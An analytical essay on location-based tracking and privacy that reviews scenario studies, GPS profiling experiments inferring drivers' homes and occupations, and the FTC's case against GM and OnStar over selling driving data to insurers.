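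Schneier (2008), in *Security vs. Privacy*, called the choice between security and privacy a false one, because door locks, burglar alarms and fences make people safer without reducing their privacy. In Schneier's view, security affects privacy only when it depends on identity, and the real conflict is between liberty and control. Locks and fences reduce what Perusco and Michael call vulnerability, so their model supports much of Schneier's objection. But security and privacy still conflict in Doug's case, because a parole tracker is useful only if it is attached to the right person.

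Solove (2011), a law professor, addressed such cases more directly in *Nothing to Hide*. He argues that the public debate treats the choice as all or nothing, and that privacy loses because a threat to life is easier to grasp than an abstract right. Protecting privacy usually means overseeing and regulating a security measure, and seldom means abandoning it. For Scott's "persons of interest", that could mean court approval, a time limit and a rule for deleting the data. Perusco and Michael come close to this when they call for caution, accountability and review in the use of counter-terrorism powers. But they still mainly ask how much privacy to give up, although the conditions of surveillance may matter more.

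In *Welcome to Oceania*, the security analyst David Meier (2009) complained instead that the 2006 paper gave no hard evidence that using a location service makes anyone less secure. He made an exception for people whose former partners stalk them, though he thought a stolen diary could serve a stalker as well. One reader replied that location data also shows a burglar when a house is empty. Meier was right to ask for evidence of harm, but he offered none for his own view that the effect on most people's safety is probably small. He also described the problem as mainly psychological, and psychological harm is the main harm to someone in Colin's position.

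### How the four themes relate

Perusco and Michael link control, trust, privacy and security in a chain. Control reduces trust, because someone who can monitor a person no longer needs to trust them. Trust increases privacy, because people who trust each other feel less need to check. Privacy requires security, because a breach would expose location data to strangers. Security strengthens control, because nobody can remove a secure tracking device without permission. They also describe control and privacy as "mutually exclusive".

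Together, the last three claims produce a paradox: privacy requires security, but security strengthens control, and control rules out privacy.

Separating the two meanings of security removes the paradox. Privacy requires encryption and access rules that protect location data from outsiders. A lock or tamper alarm on a bracelet strengthens control by protecting the tracking from interference by the wearer. An engineer can provide either kind of security without the other. Colin's family could encrypt his location data and still let him take the bracelet off, while a parole anklet could be impossible to remove yet leak its data to anyone with a receiver.

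"Control" also has two meanings. Kate has control over her own situation when her phone works, and Helen has control over Colin when she checks the bracelet. According to Abbas and colleagues, the 2006 paper recognised the first kind and called it "self-direction". A later chapter, *Location-Based Privacy, Protection, Safety, and Security*, defines the protection of location privacy as a person's control over the gathering, use and dissemination of their own location information. By that definition, control over oneself is a large part of privacy, which only someone else's control threatens.

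Even control by somebody else can vary in degree, as in the 2006 review's proposal to send alerts only about unexpected events. The 2005 paper contains evidence from a workshop that Williams, Jones and Fleuriot held with ten schoolchildren aged 11 and 12. One child welcomed the idea of being tracked because it would mean being allowed out more. A single comment cannot establish a general rule, but it does suggest that some monitoring can increase a person's freedom, a possibility the chain leaves out.

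The link between control and trust needs a similar qualification. The paper describes trust as confidence that another person will not intentionally cause harm. Helen fears that Colin will collapse, not that he will harm anyone intentionally. More trust in his intentions would not reassure her, although a better understanding of his medical risk might. Scott still relies on trust, but he now places it in the chip instead of the parolee, and Doug exploits this.

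### Whether location services are neutral

In 2007 Perusco and Michael argued that location services are not neutral. They reasoned that every location service in "Control Unwired" involves control, which implies that such services are designed to exercise it. In 2005 they had reported, without objecting, Dobson and Fisher's statement of a common view, that a technology is neutral and only its uses are good or bad.

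The inference is circular, because the authors chose which services to put in the story. Another writer could have chosen services that help hikers find their way home. Fiction can show a reader what a controlling technology would be like, but it cannot confirm that the technology is controlling by nature. The argument also relies on the broad meaning of control, which covers Kate's taxi order as well as Doug's implant, and would also cover ordinary tools such as umbrellas.

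A more convincing case would start from the design of real devices. No user can change the purpose of an anklet that raises an alarm when its wearer removes it, whereas a plain GPS receiver gives nobody power over its owner. Only some location technology, then, is built to control others. Abbas and colleagues returned to a position closer to the 2005 one, writing that control is not necessarily an evil and that everything depends on how people apply a technology.

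Perusco and Michael rejected the strong form of technological determinism, the theory that technology is the most important cause of social change. They argued that a device nobody buys cannot change society, so society shapes technology at least as much as technology shapes society. In the story, New South Wales adopts implants because its prisons are full and taxpayers object to the cost. Perusco and Michael preferred the historian Thomas Hughes's idea of technological momentum, which holds that society can influence a system while it is new, but that the system becomes harder to redirect as people invest in it and come to depend on it.

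### Preparing for effects that may become irreversible

The idea of momentum is the best defence of Perusco and Michael's method. If a society can steer a technology only in its early years, it has to think about the effects before good evidence exists. Quoting the philosopher Slavoj Žižek, they add that people can see what they are gaining and losing during a transition but no longer notice once they are used to the new technology. They accept that nobody can foresee every side effect, but argue that some preparation is better than none.

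This justifies using scenarios to find questions, as long as nobody treats them as predictions. A single story also directs attention to what its writers imagined. "Control Unwired" is about families and the state, so a reader who prepared only for its dangers would have missed the commercial sale of location data. Several stories by people with different interests would reduce this weakness, though the paper does not propose this.

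They recommend debate across disciplines and technology assessment that uses detailed scenario planning. They do not say who should carry out the assessment or what finding should stop a product, so the last two TAIDA steps remain underdeveloped. The article's list of unanswered questions is more useful to someone making a decision. The questions include whether the wearer can deactivate the device, who should decide for a person too impaired to consent, what happens when the system fails, and why anyone would consider tracking in a relationship that already has a moderate or high level of trust. Helen would have had to answer that last question before she bought the bracelet.

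## What GPS records reveal about a person

The dangers in "Control Unwired" depend on how much someone can learn from a record of a person's locations. Two small experiments tested this with real GPS records. Michael's group tracked one person in a study published in 2006. A year later, Iqbal and Lim, who did not work with Michael, built on that study by tracking five drivers and using software to draw conclusions from the records automatically.

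### One participant over two weeks

In *Location-Based Intelligence*, Michael, McNamee and colleagues (2006) tracked one civilian for two weeks with a GPS receiver and displayed the readings in a geographic information system. The participant also kept a diary. The paper's main claim is that a record becomes far more powerful when it combines latitude and longitude with speed, distance, time and elevation.

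A list of places shows where a person has been, and adding times shows how long they stayed and whether they return every Tuesday. Times also reveal speed. A receiver that moves 150 metres in ten seconds is travelling at 54 km/h, so its owner is in a vehicle. Elevation can distinguish a bridge from the road beneath it, but GPS usually measures height less accurately than horizontal position and is a poor guide to which floor of a building a person is on.

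Errors in position carry over into these derived figures. If a person stands still but one reading is ten metres too far east and the next, ten seconds later, is ten metres too far west, software that calculates speed from positions alone will report 7 km/h, a slow jog. The diary helps explain why someone was at a place, since a GPS record can show that they spent an hour at a hospital but not whether they were a patient, a visitor or a cleaner.

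The study found ethical dilemmas even when people request a tracking service and pay for it. It also suggested that location records in the wrong hands might expose a subscriber to more risk than stolen credit cards. This is worth taking seriously because people can't change where they have been the way a bank can cancel a card. But the study followed one participant for two weeks, so it couldn't measure how much harm a leak would do, and the comparison is a forecast.

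The study was probably the participant observation that McNamee (2005) reported in his honours thesis, *Ethical Issues arising from the Real Time Tracking and Monitoring of People*. McNamee identified five issues: accuracy, the editing of track data, the user's travel behaviour, the level of detail in the geographic information system, and user awareness. The level of detail matters because the same coordinates reveal little on a map of main roads and a great deal on one that names every clinic and place of worship. A record can therefore become more revealing years after its collection if somebody views it on a more detailed map.

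People who know that a device is recording them may behave differently, at least at first, which affects what a tracking study can show. The 2006 review by Michael and colleagues raised the possibility that parolees might forget about the device if they wore it long enough. Tracking would then deter them less, but the record would reflect their ordinary life more accurately.

### Edited tracks and false alibis

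McNamee's second issue matters most in court. The 2006 review warned that the software that stores tracking data also lets users change individual points, which could be used to create a false alibi or accusation. It called for extensive checks on the data and laws against jamming GPS signals.

Courts had begun to accept such records by then. In the murder case against Scott Peterson in California, the defence challenged the accuracy of a tracker that police had placed on his car, but the judge ruled that GPS was "generally accepted and fundamentally valid". That ruling was about the technology in general, so it does not establish that a particular file is unaltered.

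In *Privacy implications of automated GPS tracking and profiling*, a 2007 workshop paper, Iqbal and Lim explained that GPS devices of the time stored tracks without cryptographic protection, so anyone with compatible software could rewrite them. They concluded that GPS data was unsuitable as evidence in its existing form and cited the 2006 review for this, although the review had asked only for better validation. Motorists were already using GPS records to contest speeding fines. In their talk slides, Iqbal and Lim (2007) described a New South Wales case that ended with the charges dropped and the fine overturned.

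Their remedy was a digital signature. The device would use a secret key to calculate a code from each record, and the code would no longer match if someone later changed the record. The signature would not show who was carrying the device or reveal whether the receiver had been fed a false signal.

### How software found the drivers' homes

Iqbal and Lim wanted to know what an adversary could learn from GPS tracks without reading them by hand. They recruited an undergraduate, a research student, an academic and two support staff at their university. Each volunteer taped a Trackstick Pro logger to the dashboard and plugged it into the cigarette lighter. For at least a week, it recorded position, time, speed, elevation and temperature about six times a minute, storing the readings without transmitting them. Because the volunteers knew about the device, the experiment only partly imitated secret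 surveillance.

The software then looked for each driver's home:

1. It found every point at which the logger recorded that the ignition had gone off, and took the position just before it as the place where the car had parked.
2. On weekdays it gave more weight to stops between 3 p.m. and 10 p.m., because most people's trips at that time end at home.
3. It looked up the nearest street address to each of these stops in a national file of Australian addresses.
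4. It chose the address that came up most often.

Because of the fourth step, the method can tolerate some inaccurate readings as long as the driver keeps going home. If a car stops nearest to number 39 on four evenings, number 41 on one and a supermarket on another, the software picks number 39.

The first step is the weakest. A car at 60 km/h travels about 167 metres in the ten seconds between readings, and even a slow car may stop some way past its last recorded position. Iqbal and Lim therefore counted a result as correct if the true address lay within a buffer of four properties around it. The slides mention a buffer of two, which might mean two on each side. The table lists the results with the hours and occupations that the software inferred.

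| Volunteer | Inferred street number | Actual street number | Average time at university | Inferred occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 39 | 39 | 8 h 10 min | Academic or support staff |
| C | 7 | 11 | 7 h 58 min | Academic or support staff |
| Y | 24 or 25 | 22 | 7 h 25 min | Academic or support staff |
| U | 53 | 51 | 6 h | Undergraduate |
| J | 44 | On a different street | 12 h 18 min | Research student |

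The software found one exact address and three within the buffer. Iqbal and Lim describe all three as next door, but if odd numbers run along one side of the street, volunteer C lived two doors away. The fifth result was on the wrong street because J used an underground car park entered from a parallel road, and the last position before the ignition went off was on that road. A missing signal caused this error, but the software made it worse by treating the last reading as the parking place. According to the 2006 review, mistakes in processing were expected to matter more than mistakes in the GPS readings, and the error in J's address supports that view.

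Five volunteers are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. Even if they had been a random selection of drivers, four successes would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 28 to 99 percent. They were not randomly selected, since all five worked or studied at one university. The researchers already knew this, so the software did not have to find their workplaces.

A larger study that Iqbal and Lim cite had a much lower success rate. John Krumm collected tracks from 172 people and correctly inferred the homes of about 5 percent. Much of the difference may be due to Iqbal and Lim's decision to accept neighbouring houses. Counting only exact matches, they found one home in five. A marketing firm needs the exact address to attach a name to an anonymous track, but a stalker who knows the right street can look for the car.

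### Occupation and driving style

The software also guessed each volunteer's role at the university, using three main rules. Someone who spent a lot of time there was probably a research student. Someone who parked within a kilometre of the campus but not in its car park had no permit and was probably an undergraduate. The rest were classed as "academic or support" staff.

According to the paper, these rules held for all five people. The researchers interviewed the volunteers to check the profiles, but they do not report each volunteer's answer about occupation. The result is also weaker than it seems, because the rules fitted a group the researchers had chosen, they were not designed to distinguish an academic from a support worker, and the paper reports no test on anyone else.

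Iqbal and Lim acknowledge that the rules could fail. An academic who stays late to prepare lectures or apply for a grant would be classified as a research student. A student may be on campus to work in a café. One could add a professor who parks on the street because the car park is full, whom the software would classify as an undergraduate. The rules use a car's movements to draw conclusions about a person, and the track contains nothing that would reveal a mistake.

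The paper's text contains a mistake of this kind. It states that volunteer Y spent the longest time at the university and lived farthest away, travelling about 40 kilometres a day. In the table of results, that description fits J, who averaged 12 hours 18 minutes on campus and 40.7 kilometres of driving. Y averaged 7 hours 25 minutes and 31.2 kilometres. The mistake doesn't affect the findings, but it shows how easily a profile can be attached to the wrong person, which could lead an employer looking for idle staff to misjudge both volunteers.

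Some profiles are based on very little driving. Dividing each volunteer's total distance by the daily average gives eleven days for C but only four for U, the undergraduate. In their slides, Iqbal and Lim conceded that one week was too short for highly accurate profiles. The margin for identifying J's home was especially narrow. J left campus at 8:58 p.m. on average, so if the drive home took 54 minutes, as the morning drive did, J would typically have arrived about eight minutes before the software's 10 p.m. limit.

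The profile can be harmful even if it is incomplete. It gives the average time each volunteer left home in the morning, which is useful to a burglar, although a car's absence does not prove that the house is empty. The paper also cites Wigan and Clarke for the idea that software could compare two people's tracks to infer that they know each other, but it does not test this.

Iqbal and Lim present one volunteer's results for driving style. They marked every point where the car exceeded 80 km/h and found a moment when it slowed at 3 metres per second squared, a rate that earlier researchers considered risky. The braking figure is doubtful because a car slowing at that rate throughout the usual ten seconds between readings would lose 108 km/h, and the highest speed that any of the five volunteers reached was 101 km/h. Either two readings came much closer together than usual or the figure is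 an error. A logger that records every ten seconds will also miss most hard braking, which is over in two or three seconds. A speed above 80 km/h does not show that a driver broke the law unless the software also has the speed limit for that road.

Iqbal and Lim's experiment shows that in 2007 two researchers with a commercial GPS logger and an address file could roughly locate the homes of most people in a small group. It tested addresses and occupations, not personality, so it does not support their description of the profiles as potentially "highly predictive of personality traits". They published the work in *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine* in 2010.

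### Maps made from people's own records

*The social implications of location-based services* (Abbas, 2011) examined how people feel about others seeing their tracks, which neither earlier experiment had covered in detail. The study repeated the first experiment's two weeks of GPS logging and diary-keeping with a group of young adults, and added a personal reflection. Abbas asked the participants whether they would let a partner, parent, friend, employer or stranger monitor them. Their answers depended heavily on how much they trusted the person, whether they saw a threat to their privacy, how much control they wanted to keep, and whether they feared for their safety.

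These are close to the four themes of "Control Unwired", but this time they come from people who had just spent two weeks recording their own movements. The participants were still judging hypothetical access, and it is easier to agree in an exercise that a parent may look at the records than to live with a parent who looks at them.

*What can people do with your spatial data?* (2017), by Abbas, Michael and Michael, also draws on an observational study, probably the same one. They analysed the participants' spatial data and mapped a series of scenarios from it, covering different uses of location services and levels of risk. They meant the maps to inform public consultation and support the case for regulation.

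A map improves on the 2007 story "Control Unwired" in one respect, because it starts from places that somebody visited, whereas Perusco and Michael chose the story's events themselves. The writer still decides what the map means and how risky it is. A red line between a house and a clinic looks like evidence of something, and a reader may forget that the explanation beside it is made up.

### Insurance priced by driving data

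The experiments foreshadowed commercial uses of tracking, most clearly in car insurance. Insurers had a reasonable argument for tracking, because when everyone of the same age pays the same premium, careful drivers who seldom go out subsidise those who drive fast and often. Norwich Union in Britain and TripSense in the United States had already tried basing prices on how customers drove.

Iqbal and Lim accepted that this could be fairer but warned that an insurer with complete GPS logs could also see how hard a customer braked and how often they exceeded the speed limit, and could then raise the premium or refuse cover. Storage was becoming cheap, so a company might keep data collected for one purpose until it found another. The 2006 review had raised the broader question of whether somebody may use GPS data for a purpose other than the one it was generated for.

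Iqbal and Lim favoured having a unit in the car calculate the price. It would hold the insurer's tariff, apply it to each trip and send only the total. Coroama and Langheinrich had built such a system in 2006, and Iqbal and Lim had proposed one that also allowed anonymous payment by smart card. But neither side can easily check a disputed bill without opening the detailed record, and the insurer has to trust a device in the customer's car.

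American drivers later encountered what these designs were supposed to prevent. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission announced a complaint alleging that General Motors (GM) and its subsidiary OnStar, which provides emergency help and navigation in GM cars, had collected and sold precise location and driving behaviour data from millions of vehicles without adequate notice or consent. The companies recorded some users' positions every three seconds. The data also included every instance of hard braking, speeding and late-night driving.

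According to the complaint, GM sold this information to consumer reporting agencies, which compile files on individuals for lenders and insurers. Insurers used the reports to set rates and deny cover. Many drivers had joined a feature called Smart Driver, which GM often presented as a way to assess their own driving. The Record's *FTC proposes 5-year ban on GM selling sensitive driver info* describes an allegation that an enrolment screen offered safety and diagnostic notifications as separate from Smart Driver, even though anyone who accepted them also had to join it.

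One customer complained to GM of having signed up "so OnStar could track me", with no mention of a third party. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which Iqbal and Lim had used in 2007, explains the complaint. The theory holds that privacy depends on norms about what is appropriate to reveal in a given setting and norms about whom the recipient may share it with. The customer was content for OnStar to know the car's position, but GM broke the second kind of norm by selling the data to companies the customer had never dealt with.

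GM had already closed Smart Driver, less than two months after a *New York Times* investigation, according to Michigan Public's *General Motors agrees to not sell driver behavior data for five years* (2026). Responding to the complaint, GM told Insurance Journal (2025) that its commitments went "above and beyond existing law".

The Commission approved the final order by two votes to none. It announced the order on 14 January 2026, according to MLex's *US FTC finalizes order settling claims that GM, OnStar sold geolocation data* (2026). The FTC says GM may not disclose drivers' locations or behaviour to consumer reporting agencies for five years. For twenty years, GM must get express consent before it collects, uses or shares such data, with exceptions such as sending a location to emergency services. It must also let customers request a copy of their data and seek its deletion over that period.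 The FTC's definition of the protected data includes seat belt use and the radio stations a driver listens to. Because the case ended in a settlement, no court decided whether the allegations were true.

The trade in location data went beyond insurance. Citing the complaint, CyberInsider reports that GM also passed drivers' precise locations to Wejo, a company that dealt in vehicle data, and later to Jacobs Engineering Group. Such records could reveal a driver's daily movements and visits to sensitive places. The National Law Review reports four earlier FTC cases about location data in 2024 alone.

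If the allegations are accurate, they match the 2007 warning about insurance on almost every point: hard braking, higher premiums, refusals and the reuse of data collected for another purpose. Nothing suggests that the Wollongong or New South Wales papers influenced the Commission, which relied on a general American law against unfair and deceptive business practices.

The early papers were less accurate about how driving data would reach insurers. Iqbal and Lim expected the danger to come from insurance products that required a GPS log, but GM drivers could be affected without buying one, because GM collected the data and it reached insurers through reporting agencies. The software that deduces a home address from where a car stops at night was also unnecessary, because GM already knew who its customers were. That kind of inference remains a danger mainly when a company removes the names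 from GPS tracks and sells them as anonymous.

This case leaves other warnings untested. It involved no forged GPS track, and GM sold the data deliberately, so the case cannot show whether stolen location records do more damage than stolen credit cards. The 2007 paper also raised the concern that governments would obtain driving records from insurers, but in *Chatrie* the police got their location data from Google.

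Iqbal and Lim had found a good example of privacy protection at GM. The company's FleetView system for business vehicles had an onboard switch that employees could set to personal use, which stopped the vehicle from transmitting its location. The 2026 order requires GM to give ordinary customers a similar way to disable the collection of precise locations, if their vehicle has the necessary technology.
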